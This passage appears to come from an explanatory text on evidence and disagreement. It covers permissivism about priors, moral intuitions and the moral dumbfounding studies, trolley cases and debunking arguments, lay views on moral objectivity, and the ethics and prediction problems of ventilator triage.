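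I think Schwarz's objection is decisive against the idea that a prior is rational just because it suits someone's attitude to risk. But it doesn't refute permissivism, because a permissivist can add that a rational prior has to let people learn from experience, and many different priors do. One old rule for predicting whether the next bird will be green is to add one imaginary green bird and one imaginary blue one to the record, then use the proportion of green birds as your credence. After 17 green birds, this gives 18/19, or 95%. A slower learner might add five of each, which gives 22/27, or 81%. Both learners have concluded that the birds are mostly green, and it is hard to see what argument would prove that five is too many.

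### How much can a permissivist excuse?

Once a permissivist rules out some priors, she has to say where the permitted range ends. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* makes this the main objection to permissivism. If someone with certain evidence may have any credence from 0.6 to 0.8, something should explain why 0.8 is permissible but a slightly higher credence isn't. Defenders of uniqueness seem to owe a similar explanation of why exactly 0.7 is right, so the objection may not favour them as much as it seems to. It is still a good objection to anyone who ends an argument by saying "we just have different standards", because even if some differences in standards are reasonable, he hasn't shown that this one is. Walker, in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, argues that in many philosophical disputes permissivism can't deliver the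 result people hope for, which is that everyone involved is faultless.

Some differences fall outside any sensible range. In the beads task, a student who gives a blue bead a likelihood ratio of 2.25 instead of 1.5 has made a mistake about the jars, and she can't defend it as her own way of weighing evidence.

A permissivist also cannot excuse someone who changes his standards to suit the answer. If people differ because each has a single set of standards, then those standards and the evidence fix one answer for each person, even if he dislikes it. Finn accepted good news about his health at a credence of 0.85 but bad news only at 0.995. By the threshold formula, he counts a false belief that he is ill as 199 times as bad as a true one is good, but a false belief that he is well as less than six times as bad. Even if he insists that these are his weights, James's two aims are believing truths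 and avoiding errors, and a false belief that he is well is as much an error as a false belief that he is ill. If Finn's reason is that bad news upsets him, he is no longer weighing those two aims against each other.

The range also narrows as evidence accumulates. After 17 green birds, the fast learner is 95% confident that the next will be green and the slow learner is 81% confident, so if belief requires 90% confidence, only the fast learner would believe it. After 1,000 green birds, they are 99.9% and 99.5% confident. A permissivist can excuse much disagreement about a new drug after one small trial, but far less once doctors have tested it on thousands of patients, unless people also disagree about whether to trust the tests.

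## What counts as evidence for a moral judgement?

Doctors who disagree about whether a drug relieves pain can run a larger trial. Suppose they disagree instead about whether it is wrong to give a dying man a fatal dose because he asks for it. A trial could show how quickly the dose works, and a survey could show how often such patients change their minds or give in to pressure from relatives. Many moral disputes are partly about facts like these. But the doctors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether euthanasia is wrong, and no further measurement could settle that disagreement.

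Doctors debating assisted dying might appeal to different kinds of evidence. One might describe a particular patient and say that it would plainly be cruel to refuse him help to die. This is an intuition, a judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Another might appeal to a general principle, such as that doctors must never cause a death. A third might reply that this principle is inconsistent with switching off ventilators, which they all do. A fourth might ask patients for their views.

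An inconsistency among someone's beliefs shows that at least one of them is mistaken, but not which one. Patients' testimony is excellent evidence of how much pain they are in, but that fact doesn't settle what doctors may do about it. Turnbull and Sampson, in *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*, note that some philosophers see something wrong with accepting a moral conclusion on another person's word.

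People also disagree about which considerations are relevant. Turnbull and Sampson describe Peyton and Brenna, who respect each other's moral reasoning but disagree about eating animals. Brenna thinks their culture's acceptance of eating meat counts in its favour, while Peyton thinks it is irrelevant. Brenna would therefore take a survey showing that 95% of people approve of eating meat as further support for her view, but Peyton wouldn't count it against hers. Turnbull and Sampson argue that Peyton can sometimes reasonably keep her view while admitting that the considerations Brenna accepts don't support it. But when a careful person counts a consideration that Peyton ignores, Peyton has some reason to check whether it is relevant after all.

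### Are intuitions evidence?

A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and giving them his organs. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong. Someone who accepted the principle "always save as many lives as possible" would probably give up the principle rather than approve of the killing. That person would be treating the intuition as evidence against the principle, much as a scientist treats an observation that conflicts with a theory. The method of reflective equilibrium uses intuitions in the same way.

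It is hard to see how anyone could do without moral intuitions. A person who distrusts intuitions about cases and relies on principles still needs some reason to accept the principles, and will eventually say that one of them just seems true. "Suffering is bad" is also an intuition, though a more general one than "the surgeon must not kill the visitor".

The philosopher Robert Cummins objected that nobody has calibrated our intuitions. People could check Galileo's telescope by pointing it at a distant building and then walking over to look. We can test a witness to a bus accident by showing her buses at night and counting her mistakes, and from that we can work out the likelihood ratio of her report. We can't do the same for an intuition that an act is wrong, because nobody has a list of correct moral answers to test it against.

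One reply is that intuitions improve with experience. Lacewing discusses how they could develop into a kind of moral expertise. Experts often can't explain what they see, and an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can say how she knows. But unlike the nurse, who finds out within hours whether she was right, a person who judges that euthanasia is wrong never finds out. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which even professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts and the general principles they endorsed afterwards.

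Another objection is that a verdict is not a reason. Saying that the surgeon must not kill the visitor means that there are decisive reasons against it, such as the visitor's right to life. If those reasons are good, they should persuade us by themselves, and someone who adds "and it also seems wrong" may be counting them twice. The intuition could still be evidence of a reason that nobody has put into words yet, as a pain can be evidence of an injury that nobody has found. The strength of that evidence again depends on how reliable intuitions are.

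A moral intuition seems to deserve about as much weight as a report from a witness whose reliability nobody has checked. It should count for more if it stays the same when the cases are reworded or reordered, and if people with different upbringings and interests share it. If everyone who shares it learned it from the same teachers, their agreement counts for little more than a single source.

### Julie and Mark

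The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reported the interviews that became his best-known evidence. The interviewer told 31 American students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, which makes them feel closer.

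Most students said that what Julie and Mark did was wrong, and the interviewer then challenged their reasons. If a student mentioned inbreeding, he pointed out that the couple had used contraception. If she said that they would suffer emotionally, he reminded her that in the story they didn't. At first 20% of the students thought that what the couple did was all right, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, saying they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

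In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had never believed the sex was harmless. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100.

| Claim | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Julie and Mark will keep the secret | 83 |
| They will never do it again | 37 |
| It won't damage their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

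Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interviews with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong, so by Haidt's criteria they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. The interviewers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, who all admitted they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure, or thought they had to answer as if no harm had occurred.

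A third study looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, 14 accepted both that the sex did no harm and that harmless violations of a moral norm are acceptable. Four of the 14 had nevertheless said it was wrong. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her judgement, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one, so Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or about 2%.

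This figure is too low because 39 of the students had a possible reason to disapprove, so they could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever they said. Of the other 14, one was dumbfounded, and with so few people the true rate could be as high as a third. A student may also believe that the sex was harmful only because she has already decided that it was wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that some people may reason this way, but say that these people still have a reason. However, if their belief in harm rests entirely on their verdict, it can't support that verdict.

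In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues tested whether people who cite harm as a reason apply it consistently in other cases, and found that few did. This resembles the test for isolated demands for rigour. If someone condemns Julie and Mark for risking emotional harm but doesn't mind other people taking similar risks, she probably objects to something other than the risk.

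The same group also studied people outside Western countries. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave people arguments against their verdicts, then asked them to choose between saying that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The table shows how many chose the last option.

| Scenario | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mostly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
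|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a drug to save one's wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five people | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Sex between siblings | 17% | 18% | not asked |
| Eating flesh from a corpse | 31% | 24% | not asked |

About half the people in the Chinese and Indian samples chose that option at least once. Some may have done so to save effort, because people who claimed to have a reason were asked to type it. Still, people were about as likely to choose it for pushing a man to his death as for incest, even though an obvious reason is available in the first case.

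### Having a reason without being able to state it

People in these studies who couldn't give a reason may still have had one. In Royzman and colleagues' interviews, students withdrew reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered. Twelve of the 21 had said that Julie and Mark's behaviour could have harmed them. The interviewer replied that no harm had occurred, which doesn't address whether it could have, and most of those who had given reasons of this kind dropped at least one.

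Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, give the example of a drunk driver who gets home safely. We can still blame him, because he couldn't have known he would be lucky. In their first experiment, 238 Americans read about two cousins who had sex and a woman who ate human flesh. The more likely people thought it was that the act could have caused harm, the more wrong they thought it was (correlations of 0.64 and 0.42). People who think an act is wrong might exaggerate its risks, but in a later experiment, drawing attention to what could have gone wrong made people's verdicts harsher. So risk does seem to affect people's moral judgements, even if they don't always think to mention it.

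People's ability to state a reason also depends on how hard they are able to think. In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 1,686 participants an extra mental burden. These participants gave fewer reasons and were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts didn't change. The burden seems to have made their reasons harder to state, rather than taking the reasons away.

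How many people seem to lack a reason for their moral judgement also depends on what counts as a reason. In one of the samples in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), 20% of people admitted having no reason, or 32% if we include those who just declared that the act was wrong. Royzman and colleagues would say that someone who answers "because it's incest" has given a principle, that incest is wrong. That seems fair, since most people would say much the same if asked why cruelty is wrong.

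Some reasons may be too basic to put into words. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the anthropologists Astuti and Bloch (2015) report that people they know in Madagascar expect incest to bring calamity on everyone, such as failed crops and overturned canoes, but can't say why it should. Astuti and Bloch suggest that incest seems to threaten kinship itself, and with it all the rules people live by. This interpretation is based on years of living with these communities, and it would be hard to test. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers an alternative explanation, which is that people hardly ever discuss taboos, so they learn the verdict without any reasons. In 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. If people learn the verdict this way, some of them may really have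 no reason for it except that everyone around them agrees.

Failing to state a reason for a moral judgement is weak evidence that someone doesn't have one. English speakers, for example, can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. But a person who can't state her reason hasn't given anyone else a reason to agree with her, and stating one wouldn't show that it produced her verdict. The evidence that disgust produces such verdicts is also weak. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an analysis of more than 50 studies in which making people feel disgusted had only a tiny effect on their moral judgements (d = 0.11), which disappeared after a correction for unpublished results.

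### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is heading towards five people. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people in Western studies would divert the trolley but would not push the man, although in both cases one person dies and five live.

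Many philosophers explain the difference by the principle of double effect, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications* (Hauser and colleagues, 2007) found that the verdicts of a large online sample fitted this principle and varied little with age, education or religion. Among McHugh and colleagues' Chinese students, though, only 40% initially called the footbridge push wrong, and most of the others were neutral. People whose verdicts fit the principle don't seem to know that they follow it. *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) found that people who explained their verdicts generally mentioned the difference between acting and failing to act, and whether there was physical contact, but not the difference between means and side effects.

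Joshua Greene proposed a less flattering explanation. In 2001, he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas. Those that involved harming someone "up close and personal", such as the footbridge case, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, used this result in 2005 to argue that we should disregard our intuition about the footbridge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

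1. We object to pushing the man because the thought of attacking someone at close range alarms us, and the thought of moving a switch doesn't.
2. We react this way because our ancestors could only kill each other at close range, so they evolved an aversion to that and not to switches.
3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills by a method that has existed for a million years or one that has existed for two hundred.
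4. So our intuition responds to something irrelevant, and we shouldn't rely on it.

Greene argued more broadly that typical judgements about rights and duties come from emotional reactions, while judgements about which outcome is best depend more on reasoning. Both he and Singer thought this supported utilitarianism.

Selim Berker replied in 2009 that this argument does not depend on the brain scans. Its third premise is a moral claim, which brain scans cannot test. If we already know that it makes no difference how close the killer is, we can dismiss the intuition without knowing which parts of the brain were active. If it does make a difference, the scans show only that people's emotions respond to something important.

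Berker is right that the argument needs a moral premise. But psychologists can still tell us what our intuitions respond to, which we often don't know. In a 2009 experiment by Greene and colleagues, 31% of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, but 63% approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor. His death is a means of saving the five in both versions, so the principle of double effect can't explain why twice as many people accepted the second. Someone who had defended her verdict by that principle would learn that something else was probably influencing her too. She would then have to decide whether using her hands matters, which she can't do by experiment.

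Even if it doesn't matter, Singer's conclusion doesn't follow, because treating the two cases alike could mean leaving the switch alone instead of pushing the man. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make these cases famous, eventually concluded that a bystander may not divert the trolley either.

Greene's psychology is also open to doubt. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which some of the 917 participants had to think about reasons and others had to rely on intuition. Those who thought about reasons were more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it. If respect for moral rules were mainly an emotional reflex, one would expect reflection to weaken it.

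### When an explanation undermines a belief

Singer's argument is a debunking explanation, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified by explaining what caused it. It works if it shows that the cause would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. Suppose you think the room is at 20°C because the thermometer reads 20, and then you learn that the needle has been stuck there for years. The thermometer's reading has a likelihood ratio of 1, so you should go back to whatever you thought before you looked. Dev's suspicion about the reading trial was a partial debunking of this kind.

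Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists have since confirmed the structure by experiments that don't depend on his dream, so it would be silly to reject it because dreams are no guide to chemistry.

A good debunking explanation avoids this fallacy because it doesn't conclude that the belief is false. The room may well be at 20°C. The explanation removes one piece of support, and how much that matters depends on what else supports the belief. Miss Not's reaction to Mr Mansour's face left the testimony against him intact. But if someone's only evidence that an act is wrong is that it seems wrong to her, the cause of that impression matters a great deal, because she is relying on her intuition as one would rely on the thermometer.

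The same test, however, threatens almost every moral belief. Parents who feel that they ought to look after their children leave more descendants than parents who don't, whether or not they really ought to. Similar explanations apply to our beliefs that pain is bad and that we should return favours. Singer's own utilitarianism depends on the belief that pain is bad. He has replied that equal concern for everyone's welfare must come from reason, because evolution would have favoured concern for our relatives. He may be right, but an impartial concern for welfare still needs an explanation of why pain is bad for anyone.

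The evolutionary challenge to moral judgements doesn't seem to apply to arithmetic. Natural selection may have helped to shape our ability to count, but the explanation of why counting was useful assumes that it gave the right answers. Someone who saw three lions enter a cave and two come out, and concluded that the cave was empty, might have walked in and been killed. The explanation of why it was useful to love one's children doesn't need to assume that it was right to love them. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that if moral truths don't depend on our attitudes, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for evolution to have led us to them. She concluded that they do depend on our attitudes. David Enoch replied that survival is generally good, so a process that favours beliefs that help us survive will tend to favour true moral beliefs. His reply assumes a moral truth, but we also have to rely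 on our eyesight when we check whether it is reliable.

The test is also hard to apply to basic moral claims. We can easily imagine the room at a different temperature, but it is unclear what it would mean to imagine a world just like ours in which torturing people for fun was all right. If we can't imagine such a world, we can't say what we would have believed in it.

Debunking explanations work better when they have a narrower target. Everyone agrees that the order in which a philosopher reads two dilemmas has nothing to do with which acts are wrong, so if the order produced her verdict, she should stop relying on that verdict. Similarly, suppose a man thinks that foreigners' suffering matters less than his neighbours', but would have thought the opposite had he been born across the border. He can defend his opinion by arguing that everyone may favour their own neighbours, but not by saying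 that his neighbours really are more important. These explanations still rely on moral premises, as Berker said they must, but the person who holds the belief probably accepts those premises.

### Do moral questions have correct answers?

Asking for evidence makes sense only if there is something to get right. Psychologists have found that ordinary people think some moral questions have correct answers, whatever anyone believes, and others don't. Philosophers used to assume that people thought all of them did. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) report in *Signaling (in)tolerance* that in a 2008 study by Goodwin and Darley, 83% of people gave objectivist answers about robbery, but only 17% did about euthanasia. An objectivist answer is, roughly, that if two people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, while a relativist answer is that each can be right by their own standards.

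People are more likely to give objectivist answers when they think most others share their moral view, and Goodwin and Darley made people more objectivist by telling them that most others agreed. This may be because people take agreement as a sign that there is a fact to agree about. That is often sensible, though a whole society can be wrong about a moral question.

Moss and colleagues suggest instead that relativism is a way of showing tolerance. In one study, 440 Americans judged imaginary people who took objectivist or relativist positions on 44 moral issues. Participants thought objectivists had better character than relativists when the imaginary people shared their moral view, but preferred relativists when they disagreed. In another study, people gave more relativist answers when they had to make a good impression on someone who disagreed with them than on someone who agreed. But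 in a study of 1,094 people, Moss and colleagues told some that a person who agreed with them would evaluate them, told others that a person who disagreed would, and didn't mention evaluation to the rest, and the groups' answers didn't differ. So people can use relativism to seem tolerant, but it isn't clear that they normally do.

It isn't entirely clear what they mean by it, either. In a further study, the imaginary people explicitly said that their position applied to every moral issue, but 42% of participants thought at least one of them was talking about only some issues.

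These views probably affect how much proof people want, though Moss and colleagues didn't ask about that. If a woman thinks euthanasia is a matter of personal standards and a man argues that it is wrong, she learns at most what his standards are. She may ask whether he is sincere and consistent, but she has no reason to ask whether he is right. That would fit the experiment with mock social-media posts, where agreement swayed people less on matters of preference.

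People think that questions like whether robbery is wrong have a correct answer, and that nearly everyone knows it. They are unlikely to ask for proof that robbery is wrong, and would demand a great deal of proof from someone who denied it. That is reasonable if they have good reasons for being so confident beforehand. But people may then ask for evidence least often on the moral questions they consider most objective, while on controversial questions, where evidence would be most useful, many say there is nothing to prove.

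A person who says that euthanasia is up to each individual's conscience may be less of a relativist than she sounds. If she thinks a law against it would be unjust, even in a country where most people support the law, she believes that at least one moral question about euthanasia has a correct answer. Her opponents can then reasonably ask her for evidence.

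## Why do people disagree about triage?

Triage means deciding whom to treat first, or whom to treat at all, when there is not enough care for everyone. A doctor doing triage needs a forecast for each patient and a moral view about how much the forecasts should matter. Two doctors who choose different patients may disagree about ethics, about medicine, or about how sure one has to be before turning a patient away.

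Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the ventilator | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of survival with it | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Gain in the chance of survival | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Years of life left, if the patient survives | 5 | 30 |
| Expected years gained | 2.5 | 10.5 |

A doctor who wants to save the most lives will choose A, because the ventilator does more for A's chance of survival. One who wants to save the most years of life will choose B. A third may toss a coin, thinking that each patient has an equal claim.

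| | Ventilator to A | Ventilator to B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of survival | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| B's chance of survival | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| Expected survivors | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Expected years of life | 4.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |

If a hundred hospitals faced this choice, always choosing A would leave about 15 more people alive than always choosing B, but the survivors would have 800 fewer years left to live in total. Tossing a coin would give a result halfway between the two on both measures. It would give A and B an equal chance of getting the ventilator but not of surviving. To equalize their chances of survival, the hospital would need a weighted lottery in which A got the ventilator only 35% of the time, and each would then have a 28% chance of living.

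These three doctors agree about every number in the first table, so further tests on the patients wouldn't bring them any closer.

### Should the numbers count?

The best-known defence of the coin toss is John Taurek's 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?" Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who each need a fifth. He said he would toss a coin to give all six people an even chance, which he thought was the best way to show equal concern for them.

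Taurek argued, first, that losses to different people don't add up to a loss for anyone. If five people die, each of them loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Second, he argued that if the drug belonged to David, David would do no wrong by keeping it to save himself. But if David may prefer that outcome, Taurek argued, someone else who has the drug may prefer it too, so there can't be a general duty to save the five.

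Derek Parfit replied in "Innumerate Ethics" the following year. He thought the second argument overlooked the special permission people have to favour themselves. A man may perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it doesn't follow that a passer-by may save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Parfit answered the first argument by saying that five deaths are worse than one because more people suffer a loss, and that nobody has to imagine a single person who suffers all five losses. He denied that counting people shows them unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

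Taurek could say that each person also counts for one in a coin toss. So far the two sides just have different ideas of what it means to count people equally. Frances Kamm tried to get further without adding up losses at all. Suppose Paul is stranded on one rock, and Ruth and Sam are on another. Her argument, which she developed in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), runs roughly as follows:

1. It is worse if Ruth and Sam both die than if only Ruth dies, since the second death is bad for Sam and good for nobody.
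2. Impartially considered, Ruth's death is just as bad as Paul's.
3. So it is worse if Ruth and Sam both die than if only Paul dies.

Taurek would reject the second step. He thought Ruth's death was worse for Ruth and Paul's was worse for Paul, and that there was no further question about which was worse or whether they were equally bad. This position is consistent but hard to accept, because it implies that an earthquake that kills thousands is no worse than one that kills a single person somewhere else.

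Kamm also saw that we shouldn't always prevent the worse outcome, because doing so might be unfair. She considered a second argument, about fairness. If a rescuer tosses a coin to choose between saving Paul and saving Ruth and Sam, she does what she would have done if Sam had not been there, so Sam can complain that his life made no difference to her decision. If she instead balances Paul's claim against Ruth's, Sam's claim is left over, and she saves Ruth and Sam because of it.

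None of this applies directly to the ventilator, which can save only one person. A doctor who refuses to add up different people's losses can still compare A's loss with B's, but the comparison gives no clear answer because A would lose the larger chance of survival and B would lose more years of life. Kamm's balancing argument helps more with a policy for many patients. In 100 such choices, the ventilators would save either 50 patients like A or 35 like B. If 35 of the patients like A balance the 35 like B, the remaining 15 are in Sam's position.

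It is harder to decide how much B's extra years should count. Kamm thought that some benefits are too small to decide who lives. If we could save Paul's life, or else save Ruth's life and cure someone's sore throat, Paul should still have an even chance. Twenty-five years of life are plainly not too small a benefit, but a few extra months might be. One compromise is to count each patient's future years only up to a limit. With a limit of five years, A comes first, by 2.5 to 1.75, but B comes first once the limit exceeds about seven years. People who agree that years should count for something can therefore still choose different patients.

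Taurek made an exception that may matter more to hospitals than his main argument. He imagined a coastguard captain who can evacuate only one of two groups from an island after a volcanic eruption. The ship belongs to the public, and a policy of saving the larger group would have given everyone who might need it a better chance of survival. Taurek thought the captain could have a duty to follow such a policy. A public hospital's ventilator is more like the captain's ship than a privately owned drug. But the exception applies only if the policy is better for everyone in advance, and some people already know that it is worse for them.

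### The disability-rights objection

The figures for A don't show why A would live only five more years. A may be 85, or may be 30 with a progressive muscle disease. Many people who would favour B in the first case feel differently about the second. Someone who thinks everyone is entitled to a reasonably long life can explain this, because the 85-year-old has already had one, but someone who only adds up years can't, because A would live five more years in either case.

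In 1987 the philosopher John Harris called the second case double jeopardy. A has already had the bad luck to be ill, and a rule that counts life-years would also give A lower priority for treatment because of that illness. The objection is stronger still if the rule discounts years for poor quality of life, because other people are bad judges of that. In 1994 Gerhart and colleagues found that 18% of emergency staff thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of people who had such an injury were glad to be alive. Some of that difference may come from people adapting to their circumstances, but a doctor who relies on the staff's answers to decide whose life to save will still be mistaken about her patient.

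These worries became practical in 2020, when many American hospitals copied a framework by Douglas White and Bernard Lo. Each patient got one to four points for the severity of organ failure, plus two points if they would probably die within five years even if the treatment worked, or four if they would probably die within one. Patients with the fewest points went first. This was a compromise between saving the most lives and saving the most years of life, and B's 30 years counted for no more than six years would have. But whether A got the two points could depend on whether a doctor expected A to live for 58 months or 62.

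Other guidance was cruder. Alabama had an old emergency plan under which people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for ventilators. The state withdrew it after a federal civil rights complaint. In England, the guideline body NICE told doctors in March 2020 to use a scale that rates people as frailer if they need help with everyday tasks. But a man who has needed help with dressing all his life may have healthy lungs. Within days, after disability groups objected, NICE said that doctors shouldn't use the scale for younger people or people with stable long-term disabilities.

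Some of these objections concern bad evidence. Needing help with dressing has little bearing on whether such a man will survive pneumonia, so a doctor who counts it against him has made a mistake by anyone's principles. But some critics object even to ranking patients by an accurate forecast. Suppose B's lower chance of survival really is due to a disability. If the hospital always saves the patient who would gain more, B has a 5% chance of living, and deciding by coin toss would raise it to 22.5%. To people in B's position, the hospital's rule can look much like one that explicitly counts disability against them, even though it never mentions disability.

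The coin toss helps B at A's expense. It reduces A's chance of survival from 60% to 35%, and over a hundred such choices, seven or eight more people die. Critics can accept this and still think the coin toss is justified, just as people think it is worth spending extra money to make a building accessible, although here the loss is other people's lives. But if B were certain to die with or without the ventilator, giving it to B would help nobody, so any sensible rule has to depend at least on whether the treatment could work.

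### How well can doctors predict who will survive?

A real doctor wouldn't have figures like the 0.60 and 0.40 in the example. Many triage plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score instead. It gives up to four points for each of six organ systems, and a higher total means a sicker patient. Jean-Louis Vincent and colleagues published it in 1996 to describe the course of organ failure, not to decide who gets treatment.

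In 2021, Robert Raschke and colleagues tested how well the SOFA score separated patients who died from those who survived, using data on 675 American COVID-19 patients who had needed ventilators. Given one random patient from each group, a perfect score would always rate the one who died as sicker, and a useless score would do so half the time. SOFA did so 59% of the time. Ranking patients by age alone did better, at 66%.

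If exactly one of two patients would survive, and SOFA scores identify that patient 59% of the time, the scores have a likelihood ratio of 0.59 divided by 0.41, or about 1.4. That is slightly weaker evidence than a single blue bead in the beads task (ratio 1.5). By the same calculation, age has a ratio of about 1.9, but many triage rules forbid doctors to use it on the grounds that it is discriminatory. Doctors can therefore be left with the worse predictor for moral reasons.

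SOFA has usually done much better among intensive care patients in general. All the patients in Raschke's study were ill enough to need a ventilator, so their scores had less room to differ. But a triage team would face patients like these. The study also can't show how much a ventilator helps, because everyone in it got one. A's gain of 0.50 depends partly on what would happen to A without treatment, and doctors rarely have good data on that because they don't withhold ventilators to find out.

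The errors don't affect all patients equally. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues examined the records of more than 100,000 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 American hospitals. At the same SOFA score, Black patients were more likely to survive than white patients, so the score overestimated how many Black patients would die. A typical triage rule would have wrongly excluded 9.4% of Black patients from the highest priority group. Part of the error came from creatinine, a substance in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney function. Black patients have higher levels on average, and acute illness is not the only reason. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error.

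In another study, Hayley Gershengorn and colleagues applied a triage rule to COVID-19 patients at two hospitals and found no racial difference in the priority the patients would have received. The two findings are compatible, because equal priority can be a mistake if the scores overestimate how ill one group is.

How much this matters depends on one's moral principle. A doctor who counts lives should change her mind about A and B if B's chance of survival with the ventilator is above 0.55 rather than 0.40, and an error of that size is quite possible with a score as weak as SOFA. A doctor who counts life-years would still choose B if the ventilator raised B's chance by only nine percentage points. Learning about SOFA's failings should therefore worry the first doctor a great deal and the second hardly at all, so they can react differently without either of them reasoning badly.

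### Refusing to rank

Some doctors would refuse to rank these two patients. They might hold a moral principle that both patients have an equal claim whatever their prospects, or they might be demanding more certainty than anyone has. The table illustrates the difference with four doctors. Its first column gives each doctor's credence that the ventilator would raise A's chance of survival more than B's.

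| | Credence that A would gain more | Credence required before passing B over | Decision now | Decision if the gains were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | 0.7 | 0.5 | Chooses A | Chooses A |
| Leo | 0.7 | 0.9 | Draws lots | Chooses A |
| Mina | 0.5 | 0.6 | Draws lots | Chooses A |
| Omar | 0.7 | No credence is enough | Draws lots | Draws lots |

Leo, Mina and Omar all draw lots, and might all say "we can't put one patient above another", but for different reasons. Leo has a higher threshold than Kate. Mina distrusts the forecast, as Dev distrusted the reading trial. Omar accepts the forecast but thinks it is irrelevant.

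The question "If you knew for certain that the ventilator would raise A's chance of survival by 0.50 and B's by 0.35, would you still draw lots?" separates Omar, who would say yes, from Leo and Mina, who would say no. The question has to remove doubt about the forecast but leave both patients with a real chance. If Omar knew that A would survive with the ventilator and B would die even with it, he would choose A too, because B would have nothing to gain.

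Leo and Mina also disagree about how likely it is that A would gain more. A better score could quickly change Mina's mind, but Leo would need a much better one, and no score could change Omar's mind. An argument like Kamm's might persuade Omar, but it wouldn't change Mina's mind because she already agrees with its conclusion.

Leo's position is harder to defend than it looks. By the threshold formula, his requirement of 0.9 means he considers passing over the wrong patient nine times as bad as passing over the right one is good. But someone gets the ventilator either way. Suppose he is right to be 70% confident that the gains are 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B, and that otherwise they are reversed. Choosing A then saves about 45 or 46 patients in a hundred such cases, while drawing lots, as Leo would, saves 42 or 43. His caution leads to about three more deaths, and deciding by lot does not make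 those deaths less bad.

He could reply that a hospital wrongs a patient if it turns him away because of a faulty score, but not if he loses a fair draw. He could add that the errors in a score like SOFA don't cancel out, because they fall more heavily on some groups. This second reason is a good one when those groups have already had worse care, but it supports correcting the score first and drawing lots only if that fails.

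A doctor may also be sure of the forecast but unsure whether lives or life-years matter more. If she tosses a coin because she can't decide between the two principles, she will still toss it when the forecast is certain, so her answer to the question won't distinguish her from Omar. Unlike him, she doesn't think fairness requires a coin toss, and she would stop if someone persuaded her of either principle.

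### What the public would do

In 2020 Dominic Wilkinson and colleagues put choices like this to 763 people from a panel representing the British population. Each case involved one ventilator and two patients who differed in a single respect. Respondents could choose either patient or toss a coin. The ranges in the table cover several versions of each choice.

| Patient preferred | Share who chose that patient |
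|---|---|
| Higher chance of survival | 72–93% |
| Longer life expectancy | 78–83% |
| Shorter time on the ventilator | 88–94% |
| Younger | 71–79% |
| Less frail | 60–69% |

Most respondents would therefore count both lives and life-years, and relatively few shared Omar's view. But because the patients differed in only one respect at a time, these answers don't show whether people would choose A or B, where the two considerations conflict.

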